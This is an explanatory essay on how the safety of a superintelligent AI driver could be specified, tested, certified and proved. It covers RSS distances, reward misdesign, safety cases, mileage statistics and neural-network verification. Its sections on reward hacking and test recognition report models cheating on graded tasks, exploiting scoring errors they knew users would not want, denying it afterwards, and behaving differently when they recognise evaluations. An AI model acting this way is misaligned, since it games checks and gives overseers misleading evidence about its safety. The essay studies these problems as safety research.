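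If the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car has to respond within time *ρ* and brake at *b_min* or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which does this never hits the one in front, provided the assumptions hold. They also show that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the full set of rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the first result with a theorem prover.

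The rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake, so *b_max* is an assumption. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that better tyres or brakes can raise the limit. At 1 g, the minimum distance in the example rises to 45 metres. If the rear car hits ice and can brake at only 1.5 m/s² while the front car still has grip, the minimum distance is 132 metres. A car that always kept 132 metres would be very safe from this danger, but other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

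Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, possibly with different ones for wet or icy roads. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), values that engineers fix in advance become unsafe or too cautious as conditions change. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into many small parts, such as dry level road or wet downhill road, each with its own values and proof. The car then has to recognise which part it is in, and the proofs don't cover that judgement.

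Koopman and colleagues also found an error in the formula itself, which compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose the front car can brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 8. The rear car would stop so much sooner that the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car still closes in by about 1.9 metres before its better brakes take effect, so if it started any closer than that, it would hit the front car before they stopped. Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula. The original proof had not ruled out the error because it assumed that the front car could brake harder.

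RSS also assumes that the car knows what is around it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car cannot be guaranteed to obey even the first rule if it fails to detect the vehicle ahead.

Even so, *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS as widely adopted. RSS applies to any driver, however it chooses its manoeuvres. A superintelligent driver might estimate how hard the car in front can brake from that car's model and tyres, and safely follow more closely, but the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

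### What reward functions ask for

RSS rules out certain manoeuvres, but the driving software still has to select one of the rest. In reinforcement learning, software learns to do this by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusting itself to increase its total score. The score is calculated by a formula called the reward function, which must assign a number to everything that matters, including progress, comfort and crashes.

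In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight checks for such formulas, called reward functions, and applied them to 19 research papers on driving. They studied ten in detail, mostly after writing to the researchers for information missing from the papers. One check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave the crash a higher score.

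One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It took away 2 points if the car was fully on the pavement, 2 if it was fully in another lane, and 0.00002 for a collision that did the maximum damage. Knox and colleagues worked out the scores for a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h:

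| Outcome | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1,000 + 3 | 1,003 |
| Leaves its lane and crashes halfway | 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |

A total wreck lowers the score by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Two trips that each end in a crash score 1,002, almost the same as one safe arrival.

The two reward functions that ranked the parked car higher still allowed far too much risk. One was for crossing junctions, and it gave a car a higher score for crossing than for waiting even if nearly one crossing in six ended in a crash. None of the nine required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

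Crash penalties are sometimes kept small because a beginner crashes constantly, and a large penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The papers show that experts can publish a formula for good driving without noticing that it rewards crashes. They were research projects, one of them about a racing video game, so the results don't show how companies train the cars now on public roads.

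Some problems would remain even with better weights. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually accompany good driving rather than its results. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Progress is also hard to score. If every kilometre counts the same, a taxi that always drops passengers off halfway scores as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest.

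Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The US government valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, so avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. Engineers can then consistently compare danger with delay, but many people would object to a car that took that risk whenever it saved $12 worth of time.

All eight research teams that described their method adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the software drove acceptably. This removes the faults in the reward function that the particular software finds in that amount of training, but a more capable system could find others.

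### Why better optimisers find more gaps

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the true aim, which nobody can measure directly, from the score that stands in for it. Early in training, performance on both usually improves, because the easiest ways to raise the score are real improvements. Later, more of the remaining ways to raise the score exploit errors in it. A stronger system searches more of the possibilities, so it is more likely to find errors that a weak system might never find.

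*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an experiment in simulated traffic. The researchers wanted to shorten journeys where cars join a motorway, but they rewarded their software for raising the average speed. Small models let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger models stopped it on the slip road. For example, 19 cars might travel at 100 km/h if one waits, or all 20 at 94 km/h if it merges. Waiting earns the higher reward because the average speed is 95 km/h, even though the people in the stopped car never arrive.

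Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards in four simulations. With five of them, more capable systems did worse at the true aim. In four of those five cases the decline was sudden, so tests on a slightly weaker system would have given little warning. With the other four rewards, more capable systems did not do worse, so a flawed reward does not always lead to bad behaviour.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from programming, where models fix software and are graded by automated tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts for deliberate cheating, such as copying the official solution from a project's version history. On one benchmark, the share of passed tasks that involved cheating rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, and from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6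 Sol. The share then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra, the model that completed the parking-lot course. The models ran under different conditions, so these figures don't establish what caused the changes.

Other results are also mixed. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that more capable models generally cheated more on tests that researchers had deliberately made impossible. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for models that work with images, though the largest still exploited the reward 11.9% of the time under the best conditions tested. Training may matter more than size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for the model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a version with more reinforcement learning, and warns against inferring a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

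A more capable system is therefore better able to exploit a gap, but it won't necessarily do so. For a car, the gap could be in RSS itself. RSS allows the front car to brake at any rate up to *b_max*, and the car behind is responsible for any collision. A driver penalized only for crashes it was responsible for would have no reason to avoid braking sharply in front of a tailgater.

Closing gaps one at a time may not be enough either. When Luo and colleagues blocked one route that a model had used to reach a hidden answer, another sometimes remained open. They could repair the test and run it again, but on the road a gap may go unnoticed until it causes a crash.

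### Requirements for a superintelligence

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out and stating what people need from a system. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, ask whether requirements engineering could handle a superintelligent system. They recommend formal logic because ordinary language is ambiguous. But someone still has to connect the symbols to real things, and this leaves loopholes. "Person in the lane" may be precise in logic, but engineers still have to decide whether it covers a foot sticking out from behind a parked car.

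The specification may also be incomplete, and Kaindl and Ferdigg know of no general way to fix this. They tentatively conclude that it may be impossible to specify requirements for a superintelligence perfectly, and add that a malevolent system might ignore even a perfect specification.

They would therefore also set requirements for how people build the system. In the standard theory, engineers start with facts about the world and the goals, quality standards and preferences of the people involved. They then look for a plan that meets those goals, standards and preferences, given the facts. The theory covers only people's goals, so it doesn't account for new goals that a superintelligent system might form while running. Kaindl and Ferdigg call for an extended theory but do not supply one.

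Their argument is weaker for a system that only drives than for one with an open-ended task. Engineers can restrict where a car goes and what it controls, and a specification such as RSS can prevent many crashes without being complete. But the difficulty returns if people use a superintelligent driver because it can handle situations nobody thought to specify.

### Could the system work out what people mean?

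People get driving licences without receiving a complete specification of safe driving. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to hurry does not need to add that the driver shouldn't run anyone over. A superintelligent system would presumably understand such unstated requirements at least as well as a taxi driver, and could tell that the rule against crossing solid lines was never meant to trap cars behind a broken-down van. On this view, incomplete specifications are a problem mainly for systems too limited to see the purpose behind them.

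In *SpecBench* (2026), programming models could see some tests but not others. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, apparently because they were better at inferring what the software was supposed to do, but even the strongest did worse on these than on the visible ones. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental driving system in which a language model reads the relevant local law and advises the car, for example to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. A single model of this kind might work in many countries.

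But a system can know what people mean and still do something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that models exploited errors in its scoring even though they showed they knew users would not want this. When asked, they disavowed such cheating. GPT-6 Astra did this in none of 96 tasks, which suggests that developers may be able to train the behaviour away. But that result is still compatible with a true rate of almost 4%, and results from programming tasks may not carry over to driving.

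People also mean different things by safe driving. A passenger late for a flight, a cyclist and a resident with a sleeping baby each want the same car to drive in a different way. Better inference can show what each of them wants, but it doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail. It also doesn't settle whether a car facing two possible collisions should choose between them based on who is to blame or on the injuries each would cause.

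If the only full account of good driving is inside the system, engineers have no independent standard for checking its behaviour. Manas and colleagues warn that language models may invent rules or misread exceptions, and that their interpretations are especially hard to confirm. Software can also learn a reward function from examples of human driving, but Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate the learned function without already knowing the correct one.

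Engineers can still check parts of safe driving. People who can't write a full reward function agree that staying parked is better than crashing, and they can test any system against thousands of such comparisons. They can also set firm limits, such as the RSS distance, and leave the system to infer the rest. This is probably the most practical compromise for direct control, but the inferred part is still the hardest to verify, and it includes the rare situations that might justify using a superintelligent system.

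During development, people can see the inferences before any car acts on them. Manas and colleagues describe a method in which legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English and a program translates them into logic in a fixed, predictable way. A superintelligent system could draft such rules and search for situations where they conflict, leaving people to decide what the car should do. If a rule would leave a car stuck behind a broken-down van, they could find the problem and write an exception before the car was on the road.

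## What evidence of safety is required, and can testing supply it?

Even with a perfect specification, a company would still need evidence that a particular car meets it. Companies usually present this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Safety cases and standards

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this car can carry passengers in central Phoenix without a human driver at an acceptable risk". Engineers divide it into smaller claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night and that it stops safely if a camera fails. They support each with evidence, such as test results, design analyses or crash data, and explain why that evidence is enough. For example, a thousand successful stops for a dummy are good evidence about pedestrians only if the dummy looks and moves enough like a person.

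The explanation is often the weak part. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Four standards guide safety cases for automated cars. ISO 26262 covers harm from faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in situations where it could cause harm, and how easily a driver could prevent that harm. Higher ratings require stricter development, and hazards in a driverless car tend to be rated higher because nobody on board can step in.

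ISO 21448 covers harm from a car that works as its engineers intended but isn't good enough. For example, a camera with no fault may be unable to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Engineers following the standard search for situations where such limitations could cause harm, and try to reduce the number they haven't discovered.

UL 4600 lists what a company's safety case has to address for a vehicle without a human driver, from unusual road users to maintenance, but sets no pass mark. The company also has to keep checking after release that the safety case still holds.

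ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two ISO standards to AI components and includes requirements on training data. None of the four sets a maximum number of deaths per mile.

These standards are hard to apply to a general-purpose system. Rueß and Burton (2022) write in *Safe AI* that traditional safety engineering assumes a responsible human who can take over, behaviour predictable enough to test, a well-defined operating context and a complete specification before use. They argue that AI systems undermine all four assumptions. Restricting a robotaxi's operating domain partly restores the well-defined context. A carmaker that bought a general-purpose model from an AI company might also know little about the model's training data.

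### What the law requires

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers have to show that their system does not pose an unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what they need for this:

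- a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case covering the whole driving task
- monitoring and reporting after release

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that there is no single score to reach. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told a UN meeting in March that the drafts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the company's procedures, the safety case and monitoring, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor therefore has to judge an argument, which is more flexible than applying a fixed test but easier to get wrong.

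The forum adopted two versions of the rules. One suits places where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as the EU, Britain and Japan. The other can also work for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, but does not require them to change their laws.

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a driving system before a company uses it. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. The federal road safety agency can later investigate defects and order recalls. States decide who may operate driverless cars. California, for instance, requires permits.

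The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Authorities examine the manufacturer's safety management and tests. National law still governs where the vehicles may drive. The AI Act classes many safety components as high-risk but leaves the detailed rules for cars to vehicle law. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules.

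Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the most demanding standard for comparison with human drivers. Its safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, who are safer than the average driver. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, and companies can run pilot services under permits before then.

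None of these rules bars a general-purpose model from controlling a car. *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026) describes the UN rules as technology-neutral and performance-based. A company could in principle get approval for a superintelligent driver if it made a convincing safety case, so the practical obstacle is producing enough evidence of safety.

### Official advice on language models in industrial control

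Security agencies have taken a firmer position on factories, dams and power stations. Nine of them, from seven countries and led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means computers that run physical equipment, including systems that manage road traffic.

The agencies advise that large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their main reason is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can invent plausible but false information. They also warn that operators may struggle to explain a decision afterwards, and that AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements. They want a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, and a way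 to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

This advice to operators isn't legally binding, and it doesn't cover the driving software inside a car. The agencies don't reject all machine learning. They describe small predictive models that help keep equipment in a known safe state, and they expect language models to be more useful in business planning, working on data exported from the plant. In effect, they accept language models for analysis but advise against giving them direct control.

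The advice also reflects the models of 2025. A future system that almost never invented facts would answer the main objection, but operators would still need to receive its decisions in time and be able to explain them. An older industrial standard, IEC 61508, lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the top three of its four safety levels, though engineers can still use it if they justify the choice.

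### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Because the law mostly leaves the details to companies, their own release standards matter a great deal. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it expands to a new area, introduces a new vehicle or releases a software update that affects safety.

Waymo's release criteria cover whether the system meets its requirements, how well it performs where it will drive, whether engineers have dealt with known risks and whether monitoring would detect new ones. Waymo combines several kinds of evidence because it believes no single measure can establish safety. A steering committee and a safety board oversee the release decision. Staff predict the remaining risk before release and compare the prediction with crashes afterward.

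That comparison can reveal a mistaken safety case. But Waymo chooses its own criteria and decides whether it has met them, and it acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to make this decision. A company releasing a superintelligent driver would face the same conflict of interest and would have less experience of how such a system fails.

### How many miles are enough?

The simplest evidence is a long drive without a serious failure. If a fleet has *R* fatal failures per mile on average, and they occur independently, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is

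*P*(no failures) = e^(−*Rn*)

To show with confidence *C* that the rate is below *R*, testers need enough miles to make this probability no more than 1 − *C*. That gives

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*R*

In RAND's *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing −ln(0.05), about 3.0, by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

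One death during the test increases the distance considerably:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |

Even a fleet that was safer than human drivers would often have a death within 275 million miles. The chance of having none would be only 22% if the fleet were twice as safe, and 74% if it were ten times as safe. To show that a system was ten times as safe, testers would need 2.75 billion miles without a death.

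Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to the first figure in the table, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death rate for human drivers includes such cases, so a fair comparison has to count them for Waymo too.

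Testing for less severe failures requires much less driving. Human drivers in Waymo's cities had about 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, so two million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a system could avoid nearly all ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills many people at once.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

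Aircraft engineers met this difficulty decades ago. A common target for the most dangerous failures of an airliner's systems is less than one per billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that no practical amount of testing can establish such a rate. By the formula above, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. That would take one computer about 342,000 years, or 10,000 computers running at once about 34 years.

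Butler and Finelli classify failure rates below one per ten million hours as "ultrareliable." At an average speed of 30 miles per hour, the American death rate from driving is about 3.3 per ten million hours, so a driver only four times as safe would fall within that range.

They also considered using several versions of a program to solve the problem. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same cases difficult, so the failures may not be independent, and testing how rarely the versions fail together takes as long as testing for the original target.

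Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what a failure-free test says about the future when the tester begins with no opinion about the failure rate. In mathematical terms, every possible rate λ starts with equal weight. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the weight on each rate is proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀), because high rates would probably have produced a failure by then. Averaging over all the rates, the chance of another *t* hours without a failure is

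*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is only 50%. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the tester would first need 99,000 hours without failure. The same calculation applies to miles. A fleet that had driven 275 million miles without a death would have an even chance of at least one death in the next 275 million. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, roughly 12,000 times that distance.

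Testers can justify stronger claims about reliability if they already have good reason to expect a low failure rate, for example because the software is simple or because the same team's earlier products did well. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence but doubt that it can support claims of extreme reliability. This evidence would help least with a superintelligent driver, which would be neither simple nor much like any earlier product. Mathematical proof can also provide confidence, but it has its own difficulties.

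### Updates and simulation

The formulas also assume that the system stays the same. Waymo accumulated its miles over several years with many versions of its software, so no single version has driven close to 271 million miles. Strictly, the count starts again with each update. Engineers who keep counting the old miles implicitly assume that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

Sometimes engineers can defend a weaker assumption. Suppose an update can affect driving only at junctions with broken traffic lights, which make up one mile in every 50,000. The old evidence still covers all other driving. To show that the changed behaviour adds less than the human death rate to the system's overall death rate, engineers need about 5,500 miles of driving at such junctions (275 million miles divided by 50,000). They could drive those miles on a test track instead of waiting for power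 cuts.

That works only if the update doesn't change other behaviour. In conventional software, engineers can often trace what a change affects. Retraining a neural network alters many internal values at once, so training on traffic lights might change how the car responds to brake lights. The problem may be worse for a general-purpose model, because an AI company that retrains it to write better contracts could also change how it drives. A carmaker could freeze one version, but it would then miss safety improvements as well.

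In simulation, engineers can run every new version through the same millions of situations overnight and look for any that it handles worse. They can also focus the tests on dangerous situations. Shuo Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to create risky encounters, then corrected mathematically for how rare those encounters are in ordinary traffic. Their method estimated crash rates between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than unselected driving. At the lower figure, 275,000 well-chosen miles could provide as much evidence about crash rates as 275 million unselected miles.

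But the estimate applies only to the simulated world. If simulated pedestrians never run back for a dropped toy, a billion simulated miles won't show how the car reacts when a real one does. Engineers can compare simulated crashes with real ones, but this check is weakest for the rare events that make simulation necessary. The simulator also has to reproduce more of the world as a system's operating domain widens. A superintelligent driver would need a very broad simulation, since the best argument for using one was that it could go almost anywhere.

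### When a system can recognise a test

All of this evidence depends on the system behaving in use as it does in tests. Unlike a brake disc, software can sometimes detect a test and behave differently. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to control pollution fully only during those tests. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

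Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but general-purpose models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could distinguish 413 records of AI systems being tested from 333 records of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest at each of the three companies whose successive models the researchers compared. The records were conversations and programming sessions. Because the models had been told to look for tests, the results are better evidence that they can recognise tests than that they do so unprompted.

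Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests as tests, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned this unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognised fewer tests than Opus 4.5.

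#### Does recognition change behaviour?

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a programming task that Anthropic's models often cheat on. Adding one line, which told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1 the change was only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had also looked almost perfectly honest on most of a larger set of tasks designed to tempt it, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming test. peralice ran the experiment within a couple of days, in a single environment, and calls the findings tentative.

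By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose had a substantial effect in the opposite direction.

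These findings may be compatible, because peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring. If a model's behaviour depends on its guess about a test's purpose, tests could make a driver look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A system that thought a motorway test was measuring speed might drive faster than it would with passengers. GPT-6 Astra's refusals to drive fell after engineers renamed its connection to the car, which might be another example.

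Companies' own reports don't settle which way awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with access to the model's internal activity judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit records, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed, or by how much.

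#### What this does to the mileage calculation

Suppose a system recognises 90% of its test miles as a test and drives so carefully on them that nobody dies. A test of 275 million miles then includes only 27.5 million miles of normal driving. If nobody dies in those miles either, they show only that the death rate in normal driving is below 10.9 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. If the system recognises every test mile, a test of any length reveals nothing about normal driving. The testers would not know how many miles the system had recognised.

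Nobody has shown a car driving differently because it recognised a test. Specialised driving software probably has no concept of a test, although it may react differently to simulated images because they look different. A superintelligent system would understand that cones, dummies and a safety driver usually mean a test is under way. Whether it would have any reason to drive differently then depends on its aims, and a system that always drove well would pass without changing its behaviour.

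Tests can still show what a system is able to do. If a car swerves round a dummy without losing control, it has the necessary skill, whatever it believes about the dummy. But if the system recognises that it is being tested, the test cannot show whether it will use that skill in ordinary driving, when nobody is watching. Engineers of specialised cars mostly worry about skill, so existing standards cover skill much more than whether the system will use it.

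### What evaluators do about it

One response is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model in place of the old one, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* describes a study of GPT-5.4 that looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The replays also gave the model fewer signs that it was in a test. Tasks that use outside tools were the hardest to replay, because the new model may do something the old one never did, and another model then has to invent the tool's response.

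Carmakers can do something similar by running new software in "shadow mode", where the software receives live data from a real car but does not control the car. Engineers can then compare its decisions with the driver's on ordinary roads. Shadow mode has the same weakness as the replays, because nobody can observe how traffic would have responded to a different decision. A very capable system might also notice that its commands have no effect on the car.

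Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that this activity differed between test questions and real conversations in six openly available models. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness that it was being tested. The internal difference barely predicted which answers did contain such a sign, so it is uncertain what exactly the researchers had detected.

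Donnelly and colleagues tested such methods more directly. They trained a model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in nearly all its answers to one set of exam questions, but in only 5% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. When a prompt said that those requests were a test, the figure rose to 94%. The researchers then used the symbol to check whether existing tools could detect from the model's internal activity alone that it had recognised a test. They tried three families of tools, including ten simple classifiers, and none was reliable.

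Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested. Li and colleagues recommend the milder step of reporting how recognisable each test is alongside its results, so that a safety case can allow for it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who search for bad behaviour.

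Monitoring the system in use avoids much of the problem, since ordinary taxi rides are the real task. This is partly why Waymo's public record is strong evidence, and the UN rules require the same kind of monitoring. But this evidence arrives only after the system is carrying people. A company could limit the danger by starting with a few cars at low speed and expanding slowly, though good behaviour in a small, closely watched fleet might not continue in a large one.

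Testing is more useful when a superintelligent system only helps to build the driving software. Engineers can freeze the smaller program, run it through the same situation a thousand times and be fairly confident that it can't tell a test from real driving. They would need to choose some of the test situations themselves, because a system that overlooked flooded roads when designing the software could easily overlook them again when writing the tests.

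## Can its behaviour be proved safe in advance?

Tests cover only the cases that someone tries, and a very capable system may recognise them as tests. A mathematical proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought of, and it holds whether or not anyone is testing the system.

### What a proof of safety contains

A proof of safety has four parts. A model of the system describes what the software does with each possible input. A model of the world describes what can happen around it, such as how quickly the brakes slow the car. The specification states the safety requirements, and the derivation shows step by step that they follow from the two models.

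A neural network is already a formula, although a very long one, so engineers get the model of the system almost for free. A tiny example shows how the derivation can work. Suppose a network decides how hard a car should brake for an obstacle *x* tens of metres ahead. It first calculates two intermediate values,

*h*₁ = max(0, 2 − *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, 1 − *x*)

and then a braking rate in metres per second squared,

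*b* = 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂

The specification requires *b* to be at least 2 whenever the obstacle is within 10 metres, which corresponds to *x* between 0 and 1. Testers could try a thousand distances and still miss one that fails. Interval arithmetic covers every distance in that range at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₁ is between 1 and 2, and *h*₂ is between 0 and 1. The lowest *b* these ranges allow combines the smallest *h*₁ with the largest *h*₂, which gives 3 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 1.

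That is below the required 2, but the network may still be safe. *h*₁ equals 1 only when the obstacle is 10 metres away, and *h*₂ equals 1 only when it is touching the car, so the two can't happen together. Splitting the range in half removes most of this error:

| Distance to obstacle | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Lowest possible *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 5 m | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 2.5 |
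| 5 to 10 m | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 2 |

Both halves meet the specification, so the network meets it at every distance up to 10 metres. The true minimum is 3, and further splitting would bring the bound closer to it.

Proving a network safe is difficult because there are so many combinations to check. Each "max" unit is either at zero or above it, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A practical tool has to rule out nearly all of them without examining them one by one. Like the earlier stopping-distance proof, a proof about the network depends on assumptions about the sensors and brakes, which no calculation on the network can confirm.

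### What engineers have proved so far

The best-known success is in conventional software. According to *PROMISE* (2026), a paper on automating proofs, the seL4 project produced the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose operating system's kernel works as specified. The kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the proof in 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work on a program of about 8,700 lines. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, that verified components such as seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

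The standard example for neural networks is a set of 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Researchers wrote ten properties for the networks. One requires that a network never report "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Tools have proved that some properties hold for some networks and found counterexamples in other cases. The first attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

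*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ACAS Xu problems now have a time limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses range calculations and splitting, as in the braking example, but with much tighter bounds. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

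The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Transformers, the kind of network behind most general-purpose models, are harder to verify. One benchmark used two transformers that its designers had deliberately made small and shallow, with about 70,000 parameters each. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many.

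Most of the properties are also modest. A typical one for images is that the network gives the same answer if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. Another benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Proving either property would not show that a car will recognise a stop sign covered in snow.

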